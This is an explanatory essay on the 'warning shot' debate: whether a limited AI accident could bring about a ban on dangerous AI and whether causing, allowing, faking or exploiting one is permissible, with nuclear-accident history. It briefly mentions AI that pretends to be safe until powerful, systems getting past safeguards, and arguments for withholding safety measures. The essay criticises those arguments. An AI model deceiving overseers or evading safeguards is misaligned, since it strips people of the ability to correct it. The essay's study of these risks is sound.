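# Could a limited AI accident avert existential risk, and could it be morally permissible?

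## What the question asks and how an answer can be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction, a drastic fall in the human population lasting thousands of years, or a lasting loss of people's power to make meaningful choices about their own lives. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how large this risk is and what would reduce it. Much AI safety work is meant to make accidents rarer or milder. A smaller and more uncomfortable literature is about whether a visibly disastrous accident might help by persuading governments to stop dangerous research before it produces something worse.

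The idea was at the centre of an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of the premises is false. The authors sort the ways in which that could happen into four "survival stories":

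- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into AI powerful enough to destroy it, and the ban holds.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any powerful system that aims at humanity's destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough, and use them to estimate the probability of doom. The idea of a useful accident belongs to the cultural plateau. A ban faces three obstacles. First, there is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity. Second, governments and companies are strongly tempted to build it anyway, especially as people come to rely on it, and past some point they could no longer withdraw it. Third, developers are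 in a race, and if one stops, its rivals will continue. Cappelen and colleagues argue that to overcome these obstacles, the relevant decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and manage to coordinate.

They see three routes to that outcome. The first is reflection, in which the major governments conclude after long public debate that the technology is too dangerous to develop, much as humanity came to abolish chattel slavery. Less nobly, the powerful might ban AI because it threatens their own position. The second is persuasion by AI, in which future systems that do not want to improve themselves any further convince humanity to stop. The third is accidents, or "warning shots", which are AI-caused events, short of an existential catastrophe, that make people take the existential risk more seriously. Accidents could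 supply the missing conviction. They could also give rival governments something definite to agree on, since everyone would have seen which capability did the damage and could propose banning it. The authors do not claim that accidents remove the temptation to build, and it is hard to see how they would, since the potential profits would be much the same after a disaster as before it.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied in the same journal with *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Vredenburgh accepts that accidents are a more promising route than reflection, at least for risks that would strike in one abrupt event, and offers a further reason. One might expect reflective governments to apply the precautionary principle, which is roughly that one should not choose a policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious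 harm. But the principle does not specify how many choices to consider at once. All the decisions to build and deploy advanced AI may together carry a risk grave enough to call for caution, but a government that considers them one at a time will keep approving them, because each adds only a little risk and a good deal of value. Vredenburgh has little hope that politicians will take the longer view, given their short-sightedness about climate change.

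Vredenburgh calls the remaining strategy "deploy and hope for accidents". She closes by doubting that an accident "both morally permissible and causally effective" is likely, largely because of what the strategy would require of a regulator who adopted it. Another reply, by Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, judges strategies by the same two standards, which they call moral desirability and effectiveness. The standards are separate, since a deliberate massacre might lead to a ban and a blameless mishap might have no effect.

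### Testing effectiveness

Between an accident and a lower existential risk lies a chain of events, and every link has to hold:

1. An accident happens.
2. People blame it on AI.
3. They see it as more than a fault that engineers can fix.
4. A ban follows.
5. The ban holds.
6. The ban lowers existential risk.

Each link depends on those before it, so the probabilities multiply, and the whole chain can be unlikely even when each link is fairly likely. If each of the six links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 12 per cent chance of holding.

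The first step in the argument may fail because a serious warning shot may never come. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this the biggest problem with relying on accidents. They cite an older worry in the field that a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. With such systems, the first accident could be an existential catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues name three features that make an accident more likely to promote a ban: it is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and nobody could easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The last two matter because people will always be tempted to blame a disaster on human error, or to suppose that engineers can find and fix the faulty part. Those who profit from AI also have a reason to encourage such explanations. If a malfunction killed a small number of people, Sterri and Skjelbred expect them to present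 it as a technical glitch.

Size is harder to handle, because it pulls in two directions. Small accidents are likely but change few minds. An accident that killed half of humanity would surely convince the survivors, but it is much less likely to occur, and at the far end of the scale nobody is left to pass a ban. The overall chance of a ban by this route therefore depends on two quantities for each size of accident, and one can write it as a sum over sizes *s*:

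P(ban through an accident) = Σ P(accident of size *s*) × P(ban | accident of size *s*)

The vertical bar means "given". The terms add up correctly only if the sizes don't overlap, so *s* stands for the worst AI accident that occurs before it is too late to act. The figures below are invented.

| Worst accident | Chance that it occurs | Chance of a ban, given that it occurs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
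| Small (about ten deaths) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Middle (about ten thousand deaths) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Large (about ten million deaths) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

The remaining 0.08 is the chance of no accident. The total comes to 0.061, or about 6 per cent. The middle size contributes roughly two thirds of it, though it is neither the most likely accident nor the one most likely to lead to a ban. This is the reasoning behind the hope for an accident of just the right size, but the result depends on how quickly alarm grows with the number of deaths, which Cappelen and colleagues do not quantify. If ten thousand deaths gave only a 0.05 chance of a ban, the middle row would fall to 0.010 and the large accident would contribute most.

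The calculation also slightly overstates how much accidents help, because it includes every ban that follows one, even those that governments would have passed anyway. Strictly, the second factor should be the amount by which the accident raises the chance of a ban.

There are two ways to increase the total, and they differ morally. Suppose campaigners prepare so well that a middle-sized accident has a 0.40 chance of leading to a ban instead of 0.20. The total rises to 0.101. Suppose instead that someone makes the middle-sized accident twice as likely and the small one correspondingly less likely. The total rises to 0.099, almost the same, but this change causes, on average, about two thousand more deaths. Cappelen and colleagues call the first kind of work "accident leveraging", which makes an accident more likely to lead to a ban once it has happened.

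Cappelen and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. A limited, or non-catastrophic, accident is thus one that kills far fewer than millions and leaves society able to respond. This definition excludes the bottom row of the table, which contains the most persuasive kind of accident. An accident that killed fifty thousand people would still be non-catastrophic in this sense, although the word can make it sound mild. At the low end of the range are near-accidents, in which serious harm was close but somebody avoided or contained it. Cappelen and colleagues think these might suffice for a ban if the danger had plainly been high.

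Authors mean different things by the fifth link, that the ban holds. Cappelen and colleagues want protection for thousands of years, so the ban has to be stable, meaning that nobody has enough reason to upset it. They consider banning anything more powerful than current systems (where the line would be fuzzy), all machine learning, or even artificial computation. The ban might be enforced through treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, or controls on the specialised chips that large models need. They concede that none of the accidents usually cited as precedents has shaped a technology over a thousand years. This is a serious concession, because a ban with a 99 per cent chance of surviving any given decade would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting thirty years but only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting two thousand.

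Sterri and Skjelbred require much less. They count temporary moratoria as bans, reasoning that a pause gives researchers time to work on alignment and oversight. This makes the fifth link far easier to satisfy, but the argument then depends more on the sixth, because a moratorium lowers existential risk only if researchers use the time well and their methods work when development resumes. An accident could therefore meet one standard and fail the other, so anyone judging its effectiveness has to say which standard they are using.

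### Testing permissibility

Strictly speaking, no accident is permissible or impermissible. Only what people do about it can be. Imagine a woman who wants a speed limit on a village road and knows that the council will act only after a crash. Five relations to that crash are open to her:

- Causing it: she pours oil on the bend.
- Allowing it: she notices oil already on the bend and warns nobody.
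- Withholding a safeguard: she works for the highways department and leaves the warning sign in the depot.
- Faking it: she arranges a wrecked car and some stage blood.
- Using it afterwards: she had no part in the crash, but she takes photographs of it to the next council meeting.

A laboratory, a regulator or a campaigner can have any of these relations to an AI accident. (If somebody causes it on purpose, only the public sees it as an accident.) Two distinctions from moral philosophy help to tell the relations apart.

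The first distinction is between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water kills him, whereas someone who doesn't throw a life preserver to a drowning swimmer lets him die. Most people feel that doing harm is harder to justify, but philosophers dispute whether the distinction itself explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who has come to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. Applied to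 AI accidents, Quinn's view means that a reason might be good enough to justify letting one happen but not setting one off.

Withholding a safeguard is hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm. Philippa Foot held that a person who removes a barrier that would have stopped some harm only allows it, as does a person who fails to step in. On her account the woman would be allowing the crash even if she took down an existing sign. Fiona Woollard has since argued that it can matter whose barrier it was, and that someone who removes a protection belonging to the victim may count as doing the harm. Whether an official who removes an AI safeguard does harm or allows it may then depend on whether the public has a claim to that safeguard.

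The other distinction is between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. A man who vacuums late at night may foresee that he will wake his neighbour without intending to, whereas he would intend it if he banged on the wall to wake him. This distinction is independent of the one between doing harm and allowing it. A driver can kill a pedestrian without intending to, and a relative can let a child drown in order to inherit the child's money. So "she only let it happen" and "she never meant it to happen" are separate defences, and one may apply without the other.

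The doctrine of double effect builds on the second distinction. It holds that a harm which one foresees but does not intend can be permissible where the same harm, intended as a means or an end, is not. The standard illustration comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second. One traditional formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes, sets four conditions:

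1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the agent to try to minimize the harm, so an agent can never justify a harm just by saying they foresaw it but didn't intend it.

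Anyone who causes an accident in order to bring about a ban fails the third condition, however good the ban may be, because they use the harm as a means of frightening people into acting. A company that releases a useful product after taking real care, knowing that some accidents will happen anyway, may satisfy all four conditions. The doctrine's traditional Catholic form absolutely forbids killing innocent people as a means. Some secular versions allow harm as a means, but require a much stronger justification for it than for harm as a side effect.

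A related objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong, as passengers use bus drivers. In the sense that concerns AI accidents, using someone merely as a means is making that person's harm serve a goal they have not agreed to. The woman uses the driver who skids on her oil in this way, because the driver never agreed to be harmed to help bring about a speed limit.

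Faking a crash injures no one, but the objection still applies. Kant's own example was a false promise, and he objected that the person deceived cannot possibly agree to being treated that way. The councillors are in the same position when the crash is staged, as the public would be if an AI accident were faked.

Using a real accident afterwards is the easiest of the five to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, merely benefiting from what someone else has done does not seem to count as using that person, as when a runner enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes. The woman with the photographs goes a little further, since she deliberately uses the victims' misfortune. Philosophers have not settled whether using information about a person amounts to using the person. If it does, she may need the consent of the injured or their families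 before she shows the pictures, even though she added nothing to what they suffered on the road.

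## A disaster prevented by safety technology, and a worse one later

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the case for a useful accident with a story they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 somebody develops an AI system capable of destroying a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody intervenes, and AI laboratories keep making their systems more powerful for ten years. In 2040 they release one that can get past the 2030 safeguard, and it destroys humanity.

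The safeguard worked, yet humanity might have lasted longer without it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that much AI safety research has a "hidden opportunity cost", because work that prevents an accident may also prevent a ban. They do not conclude that anyone should let the accident happen. They point out that the opportunity cost is hard to estimate. It depends on how likely the accident was to produce a ban, how much humanity's survival depends on one, how much harm the accident would have done, and what people would have gained from AI in the years before the ban. Preventing a particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban, but it certainly spares the people the accident would have hurt.

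The story also assumes that people can stop an AI from destroying a city without alarming anyone. This is odd, given that the same authors think a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. If they are right, the safeguard did harm only because the foiled attack stayed secret or because people dismissed it. A safeguard that also kept a full record of the attempt would let the laboratory show governments what the system had nearly done. This would probably alarm people less than the destruction of a city, but it would not require any deaths.

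### Multiplying the chances of failure

The value of a ban depends on humanity's prospects without one. Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom), the probability that humanity does not survive AI. They compare their four survival stories to four coins, each with its own bias, which humanity tosses in turn and survives if any lands heads. P(doom) is therefore the product of the four stories' chances of failing, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

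One of their sample estimates belongs to an imaginary "cultural plateau fan", who thinks a ban is the most likely way to survive. The last column below shows this estimate with one number changed.

| Layer | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Chance of failure if an accident makes a ban likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | .05 | .95 | .95 |
| Cultural plateau | .3 | .7 | .5 |
| Alignment | .2 | .8 | .8 |
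| Oversight | .1 | .9 | .9 |
| P(doom) | | .4788 | .342 |

The figure of .342 is illustrative. Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate how much any accident would raise the chance of a ban. Using the table's numbers for the cultural plateau fan, each percentage point added to the chance of a ban lowers P(doom) by about 0.68 of a point.

A bare count of lives therefore gives a rather alarming result. If doom would kill eight billion people and the small city has fifty thousand inhabitants, losing the city would save lives on average even if it raised the chance of a ban by only one in a hundred thousand. So it is a weak defence of the safeguard to say that one accident would probably make little difference. Anyone defending it has to argue either that an accident might make matters worse or that nobody may trade lives in this way.

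In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that an accident might make matters worse, because a failed attempt at a cultural plateau could weaken the two layers behind it. Suppose a warning shot frightens people into attempting a ban, and AI research loses its funding. The ban eventually fails, and a powerful system emerges, mostly by improving itself. Researchers have fallen behind in the meantime, so they are less able to oversee it. The system might also learn from the record that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and treat people as a threat.

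Whether this matters depends on how good those layers were to begin with. The cultural plateau fan has little faith in them. Even if a failed ban reduced the chances of alignment and oversight to zero, the fan's P(doom) after the accident would be .95 × .5, or .475, slightly below the original .4788. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the four layers chances of .1, .2, .5 and .4, for a P(doom) of .216. Suppose an accident raises this person's chance of a ban from .2 to .3, but a failed ban would cut alignment to .4 and oversight to .3. (These changes are invented.) P(doom) then rises to about .265, even though a ban is more likely. So people who expect alignment to work have a reason to fear warning shots that people with little hope for it don't have.

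Grossi also doubts that the layers are as independent as they look. If people come to oversee AI mainly by using other AI, a failure of alignment would also disable much of oversight. Someone with no evidence who gave every layer an even chance of working would get a P(doom) of 6.25 per cent. If half of the available oversight methods rely on aligned AI, the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed falls from .5 to .25, and P(doom) rises to 9.375 per cent. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of a half. Because the formula already uses conditional probabilities, the objection applies only to the numbers people put into it. They can easily write down .5 for oversight without imagining that alignment has already failed.

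There may also be ways to survive that nobody has listed. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, mentions futures in which many superhuman systems coexist, and argues that a method that overlooks survival stories may overestimate the risk. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt it is far too high. Grossi thinks the size of the overestimate is impossible to measure. Adding a fifth layer for unknown stories, with an even chance of success, would halve the 6.25 per cent estimate. Adding four such layers would reduce it to 0.39 per cent.

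The model allows too wide a range of estimates to settle whether a particular accident would be desirable. Even the sample estimates from Cappelen and colleagues range from a P(doom) of about 66 per cent, for a pessimist who gives each layer a 10 per cent chance of success, to one in ten thousand, for an optimist who gives each layer 90 per cent.

### The doomed rock climber

Two of the three authors had already made a more sweeping argument against safety work. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for some chalk. Chalk is a safety device because it helps her hold on, but it will not get her to the top. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would fall from higher up and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

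The version about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. (A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least ten thousand deaths.)
2. Getting worse: you should expect a first failure by a more powerful AI to leave the world in a worse state.
3. Comparison: providing safety raises the level of power that you should expect AI to have reached by its first failure.
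4. Common decency: you shouldn't do something that you expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that nobody should provide AI safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present it as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not extend it to sterilised surgical instruments or locked front doors, since locking a door does not make burglars more dangerous. The argument also does not require certainty about how bad each disaster will be. A high fall onto pillows can do less damage than a low fall onto spikes, but one should still expect the high fall to be worse.

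Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne sort the possible replies into three named groups. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. The three answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. They add that safety has to be nearly perfect, with a shrinking margin for error, whereas almost any exercise of great power can do damage. And if AI itself helps to produce the safety measures, safety may keep pace with danger on average, but both will fluctuate, and one period in which danger is ahead is enough for a disaster.

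Those who favour mitigation reject the second premise. They accept that the climber will fall and want to put a net under her. The paper accepts ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, but doubts that mitigation would help much against the worst disasters, because it also depends on fallible people and nobody can bring back the dead. Mitigation may also change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, whereas an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The paper concedes that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also let her break her fall, and might be an excellent idea.

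Holists object to the third premise because it concerns only the first failure. Some of them think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider that calculation far too speculative. Other holists appeal to what the three call the point of no return. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Progress without accidents might also attract investors and bring the final disaster sooner. They admit that the effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

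This admission matters for the first premise, because whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year gives a 63 per cent chance of failure within a millennium, but only a 5 per cent chance within fifty years. If the risk also shrinks, the total may stay low for ever. For example, a risk of 1 per cent in the first century that halves in every later century never adds up to more than 2 per cent. The remarks about fallible people and small bullseyes do not establish that the risk will stay high enough to make failure certain.

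The argument can still hold if the later failure is not certain. Suppose a late failure would be ten times as bad as an early one, and that without the safeguard there would be an early failure and nothing worse afterwards. The safeguard is then worth having only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "nothing worse afterwards", because an industry may carry on after an early failure, whereas a climber with a broken ankle stops climbing. If companies do carry on, leaving out the safeguard gives the world both disasters, as in the case of the terrorist. The argument works only if the early failure ends AI development or makes the later disaster much less likely. Yet Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say in a note that it would be "somewhat naive" to expect even the larger first failure that safety measures would produce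 to end AI development for ever. A year later, Cappelen and Hawthorne, writing with Goldstein, presented accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban.

They also give too little weight to what engineers learn from small failures. They discuss learning from a serious first failure, as when a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise, but engineers learn most lessons with less harm. After an aircraft accident or a near miss, investigators work out what happened and manufacturers change the part or the procedure. Sterri and Skjelbred similarly say that preventing minor AI accidents gives insight into how to prevent catastrophic ones. If so, safety work does more than delay a disaster, because people who practise on weak systems may become better at handling strong ones.

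Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would answer that organisations apply such lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. They may be right, but this is an empirical claim and they offer no measurements. A better reason for doubt is that a powerful system might fail in ways that weaker ones never did, so the lessons would not apply to it. Learning from failures is also a problem for those who hope for warning shots, because the better engineers become at explaining and repairing a fault, the easier it is for everyone else to stop worrying about it.

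The third premise is also too broad. Some safety work does help companies build more powerful systems. Sterri and Skjelbred mention the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was meant to align AI systems and arguably also made them commercially successful. But other safety measures would slow or stop development. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *AI Safety* that the main safety measure people were arguing for was to pause or halt development, which is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne can accept this, since they list a ban on certain research among the possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is still a useful warning, but a narrower one, against safety measures whose main effect is to let developers build something more dangerous.

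### Leveraging accidents instead of preventing them

For those who take bans seriously, Cappelen and colleagues recommend accident leveraging, which means preparing to use an accident to bring about a ban. They contrast this with accident prevention, which they regard as the aim of much existing safety research. The two are compatible, since a campaigner can draft a treaty while an engineer tests a shutdown switch, and both can hope the treaty is never needed.

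Under a licensing regime, a laboratory needs permission to release a product, and the decision depends partly on an assessment of the product's dangerous capabilities. Under a liability regime, the laboratory may release what it likes but must pay for any damage. Cappelen and colleagues say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. They add that such people should hold the whole industry responsible for an accident and resist blaming a few bad actors.

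These two pieces of advice do not fit together well. If a court finds that one company was careless and orders it to pay, the public learns that a bad actor misbehaved and the law dealt with it, which is the impression that the campaigners are supposed to resist. Liability also prevents some accidents, because companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to be careful. It fails to deter the largest accidents, since a company that destroyed a city could not pay for all the damage and so has less reason to worry about the full bill. Choosing liability in order to get a warning would therefore mean relying on the law where it is weakest and where the most people die.

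The choice would not always change much, either. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes the existing pre-release regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI products, as "anemic". Until that changes, Ramakrishnan expects the field to be governed largely by the common law of torts, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Where pre-release regulation is this weak, a campaigner for liability would mainly be asking legislators not to add licences.

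Sterri and Skjelbred object to accident leveraging because they doubt that it is morally permissible to significantly raise the likelihood of serious accidents for a distant goal that may never be achieved and may prove unnecessary. They consider explicit accident leveraging closer to terrorism than their preferred alternative, which would use anger about lost jobs.

They also raise the practical objection that it is hard to campaign credibly on an accident you did nothing to prevent. Some people in the safety community would have to let the harm happen while others campaigned against it, and the plan would backfire if the public found out. This objection matters even to someone who cares only about results, because victims and their families would be the campaign's most persuasive allies, and they would have good reason to turn against it.

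Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that Sterri and Skjelbred have misunderstood the proposal. Leveraging begins after an accident has happened, and nothing in it supports causing one. They also deny that it supports allowing accidents. They say that everyone allows accidents all the time in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. The narrower, morally relevant sense applies especially when people ordinarily expect the agent to give aid and the agent knows that they could have prevented the accident. They maintain that accident leveraging does not support allowing accidents in this sense, even if it makes them more likely.

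This is a fair defence of a campaigner who spends a donation on drafting treaties when it might have gone to safety research. She has no special duty to make anyone's product safe, and she does not know of any particular accident that the money would have prevented. The defence does not apply to an engineer who has a working safeguard, is responsible for installing it, and leaves it out. By the paper's own criterion, the engineer allows the accident in the morally relevant sense, and she may do something worse than allow it.

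### Leaving out a safeguard

Philosophers have studied similar cases for decades, usually through examples involving boulders and hospital machines. Fiona Woollard surveys the main theories in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. On Philippa Foot's theory, an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent who merely lets the sequence continue allows harm, so Foot holds that removing a barrier only allows harm.

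On this theory, whether leaving out a safeguard counts as doing harm or allowing it depends on who releases the system. Suppose a company builds and sells a dangerous AI without a shutdown device. The company started the sequence that leads to the harm, so it does the harm rather than allowing it, much as a manufacturer does if it sells a car without brakes. Now suppose an independent research group has invented a shutdown device and keeps it from the company. The group allows the harm, because it fails to prevent a sequence that somebody else started.

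The research group might object that it could not have allowed a harm that wasn't yet under way, since no dangerous system existed when it withheld the device. Warren Quinn's furnace example counters this objection. A kind man regularly refuels his aged neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out and the neighbour dies. The neighbour was in no danger before the man left, but most people would still say that the man allowed the death and did not kill him. Woollard concludes that the sequence leading to the harm must be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour, whatever the order of events. She concedes that this phrase needs more explanation. The phrase would be hard to apply to a research group that had advised the company for years and whose work had made the product possible.

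It is also hard to say whether removing a safeguard that is already in place counts as doing harm or allowing it. Jeff McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he seems to kill the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die. Foot's theory is usually read as treating both as allowing harm, although Woollard disputes this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Quinn classifies agents by whether their most direct contribution to the harm was an action, which would seem to make both men killers.

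McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, argues that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and able to continue by itself, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the agent. On this test, an engineer does harm if she disables a finished shutdown device that would have run without her, but allows harm if she stops updating a filter that works only as long as she updates it. The test has critics, and many AI safeguards fall between these descriptions, since a device may run by itself for a month and then need attention.

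Failing to install a safeguard does not withdraw aid, because the aid was never in place. An outsider who doesn't install it therefore allows harm, but for the developer who releases the product, leaving it out is part of doing harm. The engineer with the device on her desk is a harder case, because she works for the company but does not own the product. Foot thought that an actor could spoil a performance by failing to turn up, which suggests that a person with an assigned role can do harm by doing nothing. Philosophers disagree about such examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

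Even if the engineer would only be allowing harm, that may not be enough to justify leaving out the device. Parents who fail to feed their child only allow the child to die, in the philosophers' sense, yet what they do is appalling. Doing harm may generally be harder to justify than allowing it, but a duty to protect someone can make allowing harm very hard to justify too. The engineer's motive also matters separately. If she leaves the device out because she wants the accident, she intends the harm, and the doctrine of double effect does not excuse her.

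A legislator who chooses liability over licences because it will prevent fewer accidents does not release any AI, so on Foot's theory the legislator allows the harm and the companies do it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could say that the legislator does not allow it in their morally relevant sense either, because nobody knows in advance which accident a licence would have prevented. But the legislator can be responsible without knowing this. A town council that leaves the railing off a bridge, knowing that a railing would save about one life a year, is responsible for the deaths even though it cannot name the victims. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne can consistently recommend preparing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, but not weakening prevention for the sake of the warning while denying that they support allowing accidents.

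## What accidents did to nuclear power and airships

Preparing to use an accident makes sense only if accidents can stop a technology. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which they say significantly affected people's ability to build reactors. But the number of deaths does not determine whether governments ban a technology. Cappelen and colleagues admit that polluted air kills about seven million people a year and cars over a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute.

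### The harm and the response

A pump failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, and a relief valve that should have closed stayed open. The control panel did not show the operators that the valve was open, so they shut off a pump that was replacing lost cooling water. About half the core melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) puts the average dose within 16 kilometres at about 0.08 millisieverts, roughly what people in Europe receive from natural sources in two weeks. Csereklyei knew of no study that had found any effect on health.

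On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, carried out a badly planned test on a reactor of unstable design after withdrawing nearly all its control rods. The reactor exploded and burned for about ten days. Csereklyei counts two immediate deaths, 56 deaths from very high doses, and up to 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which patients nearly always survive. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 further deaths among 200,000 clean-up workers. The authorities moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. Nobody knows how many people will die elsewhere, because the estimates multiply very small doses by very large populations. WePlanet DACH's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), a campaign group's paper, calls these projections "extremely uncertain".

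On 11 March 2011, a 14-metre tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and washed away the generators that powered its cooling system. Three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people, but Csereklyei reports no immediate deaths from radiation. About 85,000 people had to leave the area around the plant. Japanese officials have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed, though their count does not separate people who fled the radiation from those who fled the tsunami.

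All three were non-catastrophic accidents in the sense that Cappelen and colleagues use. Governments reacted to them very differently.

| Country | Accident | Response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three Mile Island | Stricter regulation, but no law against new reactors | No new construction for about thirty years |
| Sweden | Three Mile Island | Referendum, then a plan to close all reactors by 2010 | About two thirds of the plants still running at the end of 2010 |
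| Italy | Chernobyl | Referendum in 1987, then closure of all four plants | No plant has reopened |
| Finland | Chernobyl | Halt to construction | New reactor begun in 2005 |
| Ukraine | Chernobyl | No lasting move away from nuclear power | Over half of electricity from reactors |
| Germany | Fukushima | Older reactors closed at once, the rest to close by 2022 | Last reactors closed in April 2023 |
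| Japan | Fukushima | All 54 reactors suspended | Gradual restarts from 2015 |

Even the clearest responses had other causes. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held its referendum without Three Mile Island, but that politicians' short-term interests largely explained the decision. Chernobyl produced much greater public pressure, but the Swedish government did not speed up the closures. Germany had already decided in 2000 to give up nuclear power, and had reversed that decision shortly before Fukushima. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that the German government cancelled the reactors' extensions three days after the accident and within three months committed to a full phase-out, well before scientists could assess what had happened. The accident thus revived a policy that a large party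 already supported.

A country's distance from the accident explains little about its response. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it, and Csereklyei found no pattern when she compared the length of each country's response with its capital's distance from the reactor. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reported that Ukraine itself chose to upgrade its Soviet-era reactors and run them beyond their design lives.

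### American orders before 1979

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause?*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) found that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979.

The main reason was that utilities had planned for demand that never came. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 per cent a year after the oil shocks. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that had to borrow heavily for years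 before selling any electricity. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent generators, which increasingly shifted the risk of a reactor going over budget from captive customers to investors.

Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, but they think the other causes together mattered more. They also point out that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without a similar accident.

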